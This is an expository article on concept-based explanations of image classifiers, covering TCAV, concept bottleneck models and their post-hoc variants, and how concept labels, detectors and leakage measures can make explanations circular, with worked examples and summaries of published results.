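# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers and the problem of circular justification

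## How concept explanations work and how they can become circular

A concept-based explanation of an image classifier gives reasons for a label in terms that people already use to describe pictures, such as colours, body parts or clinical signs. A program that identifies birds might accompany the name of a species with "yellow belly", and one that sorts skin lesions might accompany "malignant" with "irregular pigment". Heat maps, an older kind of explanation, mark the pixels to which a classifier was sensitive. *Concept-based explanations* (Chen, Covert and Lee, 2022), a set of lecture slides, gives the usual motive for going beyond heat maps, which is that a bright patch does not show whether colour, texture or shape mattered.

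A concept is a nameable property, and an explanation's vocabulary is the set of concepts it may use. The explanation also needs concept labels, which record which concepts are present in which images, and a concept detector, which scores how strongly a concept is present in a new image. People who build these systems often derive the vocabulary, labels and detector from the classifier's training data. Suppose the detector learned "yellow belly" from the species label. It may then output "yellow belly" for any image that looks like that species, for whatever reason, and the explanation will agree with the prediction regardless of what the classifier used. Such an explanation is circular because its concept scores come from the class label or the classifier's own features, so its agreement with the prediction is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

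Two questions need separate answers. Does the detector find the concept it names? Does the classifier rely on that concept?

### From pixels to a label

A neural network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. In the conventional account, which Chen and colleagues teach, the first layer responds to edges, later layers to parts, and the highest to whole objects. The last layer turns the final activations, often several hundred or a few thousand numbers, into one score per class. The network then labels the photograph with the highest-scoring class.

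Training adjusts the weights in these layers until the correct class usually gets the highest score on labelled photographs. It does not require any activation to correspond to a word. Developers often reuse most of a network (the backbone) trained on a large general image collection, and train only a new last layer to classify birds or x-rays.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

One way to explain a classifier in words is to look for human concepts inside the trained network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method for this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra" collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Some of the paper's experiments used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. The analyst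 records the network's activations for both sets at one chosen layer, then fits a linear classifier that separates the striped set from the random one. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing toward the striped side.

The next step measures how the class score responds to that direction. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network up to the score of class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the concept vector of concept $C$, scaled to length one. The sensitivity is a directional derivative:

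$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

This quantity measures how fast the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny step in the striped direction. The step happens inside the network, so the picture stays the same.

The TCAV score is then the fraction of images of the class for which the sensitivity is positive. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive value, the score is 0.8. A barely positive value counts as much as a large one. Any set of pictures yields some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common, so Kim and colleagues refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

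That test rules out vectors with no stable effect. It cannot establish that a stable vector represents the concept it is named after, because a vector for stripes would also pass if it tracked something else that regularly appears with stripes in the analyst's photographs. When pictures of stripes were sorted by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO photographs showed suits and ties. A clear advantage of the method for anyone concerned about circularity is that the analyst can take the concept data, the images and labels from which the vector is learned, from outside the classifier's training set.

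### Concept bottleneck models

A developer can also build a classifier that must predict the class from concepts, rather than search for concepts in a finished network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) describe a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as a composition $f(g(x))$, where $g$ takes an image and outputs one score per concept, and $f$ predicts the class from those scores alone. To grade arthritis in knee x-rays, they used ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. To classify photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

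They compared several ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and fits $f$ to the true concept labels, without reference to each other.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to the scores that $g$ produces, mistakes included.
- Joint training fits both at once and minimises a weighted sum of the error on the class and the error on the concepts.

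How the model is trained affects what a concept score means. On the bird photographs, the independent model misclassified 24.0% of test images, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network without concepts 17.5%. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's lower error to its freedom to modify the concepts to predict the class better. A "wing colour" score modified this way may carry class information beyond the true concepts, which researchers call leakage.

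A CBM also permits interventions. A radiologist who sees that the "bone spur" score is wrong can overwrite it and watch the predicted grade change. This shows that the class prediction depends on the score. As the paper stresses, however, the intervention changes a value inside the model, not a bone spur in a patient. Concept accuracy measures whether the score tracks bone spurs, but the paper concedes in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

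### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

CBMs need concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) avoid this requirement by combining the two earlier ideas. They keep a trained backbone fixed. For each concept, they collect images with and without it (50 pairs in their experiments) and fit a concept vector $c_i$ as in TCAV. A new image gets one score per concept, the projection of its activations onto the vector, $\langle f(x), c_i\rangle / \lVert c_i\rVert^2$, where $f$ now stands for the backbone. They then train a linear classifier to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero so that a person can read the rest.

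When no labelled concept images exist, researchers can use a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. One such model, CLIP, represents pictures and phrases as vectors in a shared space, so the vector for the word "stripes" can serve directly as the concept vector. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) treats concept images from an auxiliary dataset and concept labels from a vision-language model as the two standard approaches today.

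The new linear layer in a post-hoc CBM is a new classifier, so its weights describe its own predictions rather than those of the original model. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 70.1% accuracy and the post-hoc CBM with labelled concepts reached 52.0%, so the two must disagree on at least 18% of the images. To recover the lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a hybrid that adds a second path straight from the activations to the class. The hybrid recovers most of the loss, reaching 68.0%, but it does so through the path that bypasses the concepts, so its concept weights explain only part of its predictions.

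### Justifying a label and reporting how it came about

All these designs produce a sentence of the form "this is an A because of B". People use such sentences for two purposes, which Hendricks, Akata and colleagues distinguished early, in *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016). An introspective explanation reports how the model determined its output. Their example is that a bird is a Western Grebe because a certain filter in the network has a high activation. A justification explains how the visible evidence fits the output, such as that the bird is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes. They chose to generate justifications because these may be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision.

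The system first uses a bird classifier to predict a species. A language network then uses the image features and the predicted species to write a sentence, one word at a time. Training rewards sentences that match what people wrote about the photograph and contain enough detail for another network to guess the species from the words alone. Neither reward depends on how the classifier reached its prediction.

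Two baselines in the paper show how well a model can write explanations from the label alone. The "definition" model received only the species name, and the "description" model received only the photograph. On METEOR, which measures overlap with sentences people had written about each photograph, the definition model scored 27.9 and the description model 27.7. Two experienced bird watchers ranked five sentences for each of 91 images and also gave the definition model a slightly better average rank (2.92 against 3.11, where 1 is best). The full system, which received both inputs, beat both baselines on every measure. But a sentence that fits the picture and satisfies an expert is still weak evidence that the model used the picture, and even weaker evidence that the classifier used the features the sentence mentions.

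Hendricks and colleagues also deliberately gave their system the wrong species. Given a photograph of a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", it described colours that the bird did not have. The photograph still had some influence, since for an orange oriole with the same false label, the system described red and yellow, close to the real colours. In a follow-up paper, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks, Hu and colleagues warned that such a system may learn to mention an attribute common in the class "without even looking at the image". They added a component that checks each phrase against a region of the photograph, which makes the sentence more likely to be true of the bird. By their own account, their aim was still rationalisation, so the check was not meant to show what the classifier had used.

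A justification of this kind is post-hoc, meaning that it fits the predicted class but wasn't derived from the process that produced the prediction. It can still be useful. For example, museum visitors can learn to tell two warblers apart from a label that gives such a justification, however the computer classified the birds. But it is a mistake to present the justification as an account of the computation.

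Current general-purpose models further blur the line between classifying and explaining, because one model outputs both the class and the reasons. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models a few labelled example images and asked them to classify a new one under five conditions. The required output ranged from a label alone, through free text and lists of features, to axioms in a formal logic. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the axioms. Most of that drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. A model could also name the right flower species but give the wrong number of petals for the flower in the picture.

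A separate model graded the explanations on nine scales, and high scores for naming features that distinguish the class correlated with correct answers. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had found the distinguishing evidence. But the same correlation would appear if a model chose the species first and then generated a typical description of its flowers. The grader received the image and the text, neither of which shows how the model chose the label.

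### Where explanation and classifier can share data

Circularity can enter a concept explanation at five places.

1. The choice of words. Yuksekgonul and colleagues drew some of their vocabularies from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts, by looking up each class name: a cat has whiskers and sharp claws, a truck has a bumper. Other developers ask a language model what a class looks like. Every word on such a list already suits some class, so the explanation will sound right whichever word it picks. If the classifier depends on something that nobody would mention in describing a cat, the list has no name for it, and the credit goes to whiskers.

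2. The concept labels. A dataset's editors may copy the labels from a description of the class, as Koh and colleagues in effect did when they gave all birds of a species the same attributes. "Yellow belly" is then a function of the species, and a detector can satisfy the labels by recognising the species. Labels from a vision-language model bring that model's habits with them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that supervision from CLIP is only as reliable as CLIP, which may not reflect what is in an individual image. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that random mistakes can cancel out in training while consistent ones cannot, for instance when the labelling model always reports "sky" and "clouds" together.

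3. The detector's training images. If the detector learns from the photographs that trained the classifier, both meet the same accidents of collection and can learn the same shortcut. Images from elsewhere remove that risk and bring another, since a concept may look different there and the detector may fail on the pictures it is supposed to explain. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, advise choosing concept data that resemble the classifier's training data. That is sensible advice against the second risk, and it pulls directly against independence.

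4. The network features. Most detectors read the activations of the network under study, and training has already arranged those activations to tell the classes apart. A detector can therefore pick up the class and present it under the name of a concept. FLUENT, the expert-rule system of Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, trains its label predictor and its concept predictors on features from the same backbone, and its authors state that the selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. Separate features would avoid the common source, but a detector on a separate network gives no view of the classifier's computation. Some other test would have to supply that.

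5. The test images. Held-out photographs from the same collection contain the same coincidences, so they cannot expose a detector that depends on them. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, show a CBM variant that correctly predicts a lamp's shade and a cat's leg while the evidence for those scores peaks on the lamp's stem and on the background. In Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a set of measurements for comparing such models, high accuracy on both concepts and classes likewise goes together with poor localisation.

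A vocabulary is independent when people produced its words, image labels and test images without using the classifier or its training labels. Some of these can be independent when others are not. For example, an ornithologist may write the list of words from field experience, but a script may then assign them to photographs by looking up each photograph's species label.

### An invented example: the watermark

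Suppose a collection holds 500 photographs of species A, which has a yellow belly, and 500 of species B, which has a white one. One photographer took all the photographs of A, and each has a watermark in the corner. The curators label every photograph of A "yellow belly" because the field guide describes the species that way, even though a branch hides the belly in 50 of them.

A developer trains a classifier on this collection, then trains a "yellow belly" detector on the same photographs, and both learn to detect the watermark. For a photograph $x$, $y(x)$ is the species (1 for A, 0 for B), $c(x)$ is the concept label, and $w(x)$ is the presence of the watermark. On every photograph in the collection $y(x) = c(x) = w(x)$, so a detector that computes $w$ makes no errors in training or on held-out photographs from the same source. A detector that actually detected yellow bellies would miss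 the 50 hidden ones and score 95% against these labels over the whole collection. If the developer chooses between the two detectors by accuracy, they will choose the one that detects the watermark.

The table sets the two detectors beside the classifier. The last two photographs do not occur in the collection; somebody has to make them.

| Photograph | Classifier (learned the watermark) | Detector that learned the watermark | Detector that learned the belly |
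|---|---|---|---|
| A, watermark, belly visible | A | yellow belly | yellow belly |
| B, no watermark | B | no yellow belly | no yellow belly |
| A, watermark, belly hidden | A | yellow belly | no yellow belly |
| A, watermark cropped off, belly visible | B | no yellow belly | yellow belly |
| B, watermark pasted in | A | yellow belly | no yellow belly |

The watermark detector agrees with the classifier in every row, including those where both are wrong about the bird. Anyone who judged explanations by their agreement with the prediction would therefore prefer the watermark detector.

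*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of real photographs, recognised horses largely by a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier stopped labelling a picture "horse" when the researchers cut the tag out, and changed its label for a photograph of a car from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag in.

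Concept detectors can also rely on what usually surrounds a concept instead of the concept itself. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained ordinary detectors, called concept vectors, for 148 object concepts. For each concept, they then gathered pictures that the detector had wrongly accepted, such as scenes without a horse that it classified as containing one. They trained a second detector to separate these false positives from other pictures without a horse, so it never received a horse as a positive example. When tested on pictures with and without the concept, the second detectors averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. A detector can evidently get most of its above-chance accuracy from a concept's usual surroundings, and accuracy alone would not reveal this.

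### Valid detectors and faithful explanations

A detector is valid if, on the images being explained, it responds to the concept it is named after. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the classifier used to compute its output. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. For example, Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful when it recovers the true concepts on the task's images, which is called validity here.

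The bird example shows that either property can hold without the other. If we attach the detector that learned the belly to the classifier that learned the watermark, the explanation for an ordinary photograph of A reads "species A, yellow belly". The detector is valid because the bird has a yellow belly and the detector found it. But the explanation is unfaithful because the classifier used the watermark. We can confirm this by cropping out the corner with the watermark, which changes the label to B while the detector still reports "yellow belly".

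An explanation can also be faithful by luck when its detector is not valid. This happens if the classifier was trained on another collection, without watermarks, and learned to use the belly, while the detector still relies on the watermark. For the same ordinary photograph, the explanation is again "species A, yellow belly", and it now correctly names what the classifier used. But if the watermark is pasted onto a photograph of species B, the detector reports a yellow belly because of the watermark, and the explanation is no longer faithful.

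These failures affect the three designs differently. A CBM forces the class prediction to depend on the score called "yellow belly", so a report that the score determined the prediction is correct by construction. But if the score tracks the watermark, the prediction depends on the watermark, and the explanation is wrong to call it a yellow belly. A post-hoc CBM has the same weakness, and its explanation describes the new classifier, not necessarily the original one. TCAV leaves the original classifier in place and measures its sensitivity directly, but along a vector whose meaning depends on the concept data. If the analyst uses watermarked photographs as examples of "yellow belly" and unmarked ones as the random set, the vector may well point towards the watermark. Because the classifier is sensitive to watermarks, the derivative could then be positive for every photograph of A, giving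 a score of 1.0 that holds across all 500 refits. This would look like strong evidence that the classifier relies on yellow bellies.

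## What can be proved about concepts and labels that share data

A circular explanation can arise even without an unlucky collection of photographs like the one in the watermark example. If the concept labels follow from the class label, any accurate bird classifier can also be used as an accurate concept detector, even if nothing in it responds to a belly or a beak.

### Looking up the concepts from the class

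Suppose each class has one fixed list of concepts, so that an image $x$ of class $y$ has the concept labels $c = \varphi(y)$. The bird data of Koh and colleagues have this form, because all birds of a species share the same attributes. Take any classifier that guesses a class $\hat y(x)$, and build a detector that looks up the guessed class in the list: $\hat c(x) = \varphi(\hat y(x))$. The proof takes two lines:

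1. If $\hat y(x) = y$, then $\hat c(x) = \varphi(\hat y(x)) = \varphi(y) = c$, so all the concepts are right.
2. The images with the right concepts therefore include all images with the right class, and $P(\hat c = c) \ge P(\hat y = y)$.

The detector usually does better than this on single concepts, because when it guesses the wrong species, that species tends to resemble the right one. The ordinary network of Koh and colleagues classified 82.5% of the test photographs correctly. Suppose that when it is wrong, the species it predicts shares 90 of the 112 attributes with the true one. The lookup detector then gets 82.5% + 17.5% × 90/112, or about 96.6%, of the attribute labels right. Most of the CBMs that Alshami and colleagues trained on bird photographs reach 95% or 96%, so concept accuracy that high is not evidence that a model has located the birds' bellies in the photographs.

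Testing on held-out photographs cannot reveal the lookup, because their labels come from the same list. As in the watermark example, a detector that looks for the belly even scores lower when a branch hides it. The argument still holds if the labels vary somewhat within a class. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of images have labels that differ from their class's list, the lookup detector is still right on at least a fraction $P(\hat y = y) - \varepsilon$ of all images.

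Interventions also fail to distinguish a detector that looks up attributes from one that examines the bird. Each species in these data has its own profile of attributes, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, so a final classifier can learn to identify the species from its complete profile. If a tester overwrites all the attributes with the true ones, the prediction becomes correct with either detector. To tell the detectors apart, a tester needs images in which the attribute changes while the species stays the same, and labels that record the change.

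### Leakage and how to score it

Leakage is the class information in concept scores beyond what the true concepts carry, and researchers measure it in bits. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the image. With four equally likely classes it is 2 bits, because two yes/no questions are enough to identify the class. The mutual information $I(a;y)$ is how much knowing $a$ reduces that uncertainty on average.

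Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, developed a framework for measuring leakage in these terms. Their concept-to-label leakage score, in the form that Alshami and colleagues use, starts from how much more the predicted score $\hat c_i$ for a concept reveals about the class than the true label $c_i$ does:

$$\Delta_i = I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)$$

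The leakage score is this excess divided by $H(y)$, or zero if the excess is negative.

The subtraction matters because a true concept may tell us a lot about the class. Stripes are strong evidence of a zebra, for example, and a stripe detector should not be penalised for that. A companion score applies the same correction to pairs of concepts. It would be high if, say, a detector's output for a tumour's grade also carried information about its stage, beyond the natural correlation between the two.

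Take four equally likely species and a concept detector that gives a different score to each:

| Species | True label for "yellow belly" | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.7 |
| C | no | 0.3 |
| D | no | 0.1 |

The true label cuts four candidates to two, which gives 1 bit of information. The soft score identifies the species, which gives 2 bits. The leakage is therefore $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Yet the detector is right every time if scores above 0.5 count as "yes". A final classifier that receives 0.7 can output species B, and the explanation will be "B, because of the yellow belly", although a yellow belly fits A and B equally well. If the developer rounds the scores to yes or no, the extra bit disappears and the leakage is zero.

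A leakage of zero does not rule out the lookup detector, however. When the concept label is a fixed function of the class, the class determines it completely, so $I(c_i;y) = H(c_i)$. Now take any yes/no detector whose output is "yes" as often as the label is. Its information about the class cannot exceed its own entropy, so

$$I(\hat c_i;y) \le H(\hat c_i) = H(c_i) = I(c_i;y)$$

and the score is zero whatever the detector responds to. With class-level labels, in other words, a low score for a yes/no model is close to an arithmetic certainty. The score compares the detector with the labels, and here the labels already contain the circularity. Schmalwasser and colleagues likewise observe that a concept layer can fail to recover the true concepts without leaking, and can leak without failing.

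Other researchers use the word "leakage" differently, so figures from different papers are often not comparable. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another information-theoretic measure and show on synthetic data that it follows the trend in leakage. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use leakage to mean that relevant information does not support the decision, and they measure how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the decision. All the information-theoretic measures have to be estimated when scores are continuous, which gets harder as a concept's representation grows from one number to many.

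### Why random directions can serve as concepts

A post-hoc CBM computes its concept scores from a trained network's activations, which already contain enough information to classify the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the concept vectors can point in random directions without reducing the model's accuracy.

A small example shows why. Suppose a network summarises each image in two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and outputs species A when $a_1 - 2a_2$ is positive. Pick three arbitrary directions, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$, and call them "yellow belly", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet". An image with activations $(3,1)$ gets the scores

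$$s_1 = 3 + 1 = 4, \qquad s_2 = 3 - 1 = 2, \qquad s_3 = 3$$

The activations can be worked out again from the scores, for this image or any other:

$$a_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3} = 3, \qquad a_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{2} = 1$$

Substituting these into the original rule gives

$$a_1 - 2a_2 = -\tfrac{2}{3}s_1 + \tfrac{4}{3}s_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}s_3$$

which is 1 for this image, as before. A new linear classifier with these three weights agrees with the original network on every image. Its weights also look like an explanation: species A has a hooked beak and lacks a yellow belly. But the names were arbitrary, and any others would have fitted as well.

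The general proof has the same structure and makes three assumptions:

- The activations lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, so that $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $z$ has $m$ entries.
- The original classifier is linear apart from the final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities: $g(a) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wa)$.
- The concept scores are $s = \sigma(Pa)$, where $P$ is a matrix of $K$ random directions drawn from a normal distribution, $K$ is at least $m$, and $\sigma$ is a function that can be inverted, such as tanh.

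Undoing $\sigma$ gives $\sigma^{-1}(s) = PUz$. Because $P$ is random and $K \ge m$, the columns of $PU$ are linearly independent with probability 1. The matrix therefore has a pseudoinverse $(PU)^\dagger$ that reverses it, so $z = (PU)^\dagger \sigma^{-1}(s)$, and multiplying by $U$ recovers the activations. The new classifier

$$h(s) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W\,U(PU)^\dagger \sigma^{-1}(s)\right)$$

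makes exactly the predictions of the original. In the two-dimensional example, $U$ is the identity, $\sigma$ leaves its input unchanged, and the two recovery formulas are the rows of the pseudoinverse.

The number of concepts $K$ has to reach $m$, which may be far smaller than the number of activations $d$. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, earlier work had shown only that the expected error vanishes as $K$ approaches $d$. They also treat the more realistic case in which the activations lie near a curved surface with $m$ dimensions. In that case, a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, guarantees that the distances between activations are approximately preserved if $K$ grows in proportion to $m$ and to the logarithm of $d$. A sufficiently flexible non-linear classifier could then approximate the original. This depends on the activations having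 such a low-dimensional shape, and Schmalwasser and colleagues warn that this may not always be true.

The construction can fail in real systems for two reasons. First, the final classifier must be fitted to the random scores, so the construction would not work with a rule that an expert wrote in advance. Second, the reconstruction generally gives every concept some weight, whereas the penalty in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc CBM pushes most weights to zero. The proof doesn't cover classifiers trained with that penalty, but in experiments random directions have reached competitive accuracy with trained final classifiers. High accuracy in a post-hoc CBM is therefore poor evidence that its concept vectors represent the concepts they are named after.

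### Whether a concept bottleneck restricts information

CBMs train their concept scores on labels, which rules out purely random directions. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that these scores can still carry other information about the image, despite the name "bottleneck". Training optimises each score to predict its concept but does not penalise it for carrying other information. In statistical terms, the score is sufficient for the concept (it contains all the information about the concept) but need not be minimal (containing only that information). In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly.

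When the concept vocabulary does not fully determine the class, a jointly trained model gains accuracy from any extra information its concept scores carry. The scores can also carry extra information that does not improve accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues trained CBMs to predict an object's shape in Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images. The concept scores removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was not in the vocabulary and is irrelevant to shape.

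Their proposed repair, the minimal CBM, adds a component that works in the opposite direction and predicts the score $z_j$ from the concept label $c_j$. Training then includes a penalty for the difference between this prediction and the score the image produces:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the penalty reaches zero, all images with the same concept label have the same distribution of scores, so the score contains no information about the image beyond the label. For a yes/no concept, the penalty amounts to the squared distance between the network's output and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the four-species example, the penalty would pull the scores of A and B together and remove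 the extra bit of information.

Fixed targets also make interventions better defined. In an ordinary CBM whose scores have no fixed scale, a user who wants to mark a concept as present must choose a number to represent "present", usually the 95th percentile of that concept's scores. The score may also carry other information, so overwriting it can remove something the final classifier was using. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary CBM could increase its error.

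To test the repair, they left some known attributes out of the vocabulary and measured how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the concept scores removed, beyond what the true concepts did. The table gives the results for class-relevant attributes under the strongest penalty they tried. MPI3D, like Shapes3D, varies a few known factors such as an object's shape and position. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes.

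| Dataset | Uncertainty removed, ordinary CBM | Uncertainty removed, minimal CBM | Class accuracy, ordinary CBM | Class accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

On MPI3D and Shapes3D, the penalty removed the extra information and class accuracy collapsed. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably conclude that the ordinary models had relied on attributes outside the vocabulary for their accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed very little, and they acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on highly varied datasets. The penalty's effect may also depend on the set-up. Almudévar and colleagues' minimal CBMs got about 96% of bird concepts right, but those of Alshami and colleagues, which used a larger set of attributes, got only 72%.

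More importantly for circularity, the minimal CBM does not rule out the lookup detector. The penalty compares each score with the concept label. If the label comes from the class, a network that recognises the species and outputs 3 or −3 to match that species' label satisfies the penalty on every image it classifies correctly.

#### Yes/no concepts

A simpler method is to round each score to yes or no before the final classifier receives it. Researchers call the rounded scores hard concepts and the unrounded ones soft concepts. Alshami and colleagues compared the two on PartImageNet, which has 40 part concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given all the true concepts can reach only about 12% accuracy. The hard models reached 9% to 10%, while the soft models reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network.

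All the models had a concept accuracy of 98% or 99%. So roughly 60 percentage points of the soft models' class accuracy came from something other than the presence or absence of the listed parts. This is a clear case of leakage, and measuring concept accuracy does not detect it.

Leakage is still possible after rounding. Eight yes/no answers are enough to give each of 158 classes its own code, so a model with 40 concepts could encode the class in a pattern of wrong answers. Good concept accuracy limits how much a model can encode this way, and the hard models' low class accuracy suggests that they encoded little.

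#### A penalty on the leakage score

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep soft concepts and train the model to leak less. Their system, f-CBM, classifies images with accompanying text. It adds a version of the leakage score to the training loss, the square of $\hat\Delta_i / H(y)$, where $\hat\Delta_i$ is a differentiable estimate of the excess $\Delta_i$. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training so that it does not interfere with early concept learning. f-CBM also replaces the usual linear final layer with one that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class. A final layer that is too simple can itself cause leakage, because the concept scores take on extra information to compensate.

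On news articles in four categories, adding the penalty reduced leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The more flexible final layer halved the error on concepts. The improvement in the leakage score is not surprising, because the penalty targets it directly. The intervention test is more persuasive, because f-CBM was the only method whose accuracy improved consistently as the researchers corrected more concepts.

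The results on 15 bird species are mixed. With the larger of two backbones, f-CBM leaked more than a CBM with independent training (0.045 against 0.025) but classified more birds correctly (85.3% against 72.3%). The text also came from the bird attributes, so the model received a paraphrase of many of the concepts it was supposed to detect.

A further problem with the penalty is that the "true" concept $c_i$ in the excess $\Delta_i$ is a similarity score from another model, so any class information in that score counts as legitimate. Because the penalty squares the excess, it also penalises f-CBM for carrying less class information than the labelling model supplied. If the labelling model gives "yellow belly" a high score whenever it recognises a certain species, the penalty encourages f-CBM to do the same.

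### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga rejects the premise behind these repairs, that leakage is always a defect. The argument starts from incomplete vocabularies, such as one that includes fur and stripes but not scales, which makes reptiles hard to recognise. Formally, a vocabulary is incomplete when $I(Y;X \mid C) > 0$, that is, when the image contains class information that the true concepts lack. A model restricted to the true concepts cannot use that information, however well it is trained.

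Concept sets are also usually incomplete, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Automatically generated vocabularies don't solve the problem, since the models built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. The paper cites user studies indicating that few people will accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability. For CBMs to be useful outside benchmarks, some class information has to reach the final classifier by a route other than the concepts.

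The proposal is to control this information rather than eliminate it. Suppose each concept representation $\hat C_i$ splits into a part $\bar C_i$, which an intervention overwrites, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C) \qquad \text{(sufficiency)}$$

$$I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}) \qquad \text{(localisation)}$$

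The subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. Sufficiency requires the residuals to supply all the class information that the vocabulary lacks. Localisation requires the class information that a concept adds to be in the part that an intervention changes, so that a user's correction has the effect it should.

To get sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term for the class error that remains after all the concepts have been set to their true values. With a final classifier flexible enough to fit the true class probabilities, the lowest possible value of this term is

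$$H(Y \mid C,R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C)$$

Training cannot change $H(Y \mid C)$, so minimising the loss maximises the class information in the residual. The theorem assumes that interventions are already localised. Localisation itself is supported only by the hypothesis that training favours simple solutions and that keeping a concept where interventions change it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

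Espinosa Zarlenga cut the bird vocabulary from 112 concepts to 22 and compared a CBM that used independent training to limit leakage with a hybrid that had 500 extra unlabelled activations beside its concept scores. The hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy and the independent model 47.6%. They detected concepts almost equally well, and the hybrid benefited more from corrections. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the new loss term, the hybrid and the independent model shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore challenges critics to name a measure by which the hybrid is less interpretable.

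Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when the vocabulary is incomplete, that benign leakage does not guarantee that the final classifier will use the concepts properly, and that directly optimising for localisation is often intractable. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that a user who reads a leaky model's concept scores cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning, and that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn and may weaken interventions when the images change. The paper does not try to refute these last two concerns, on the grounds that shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks.

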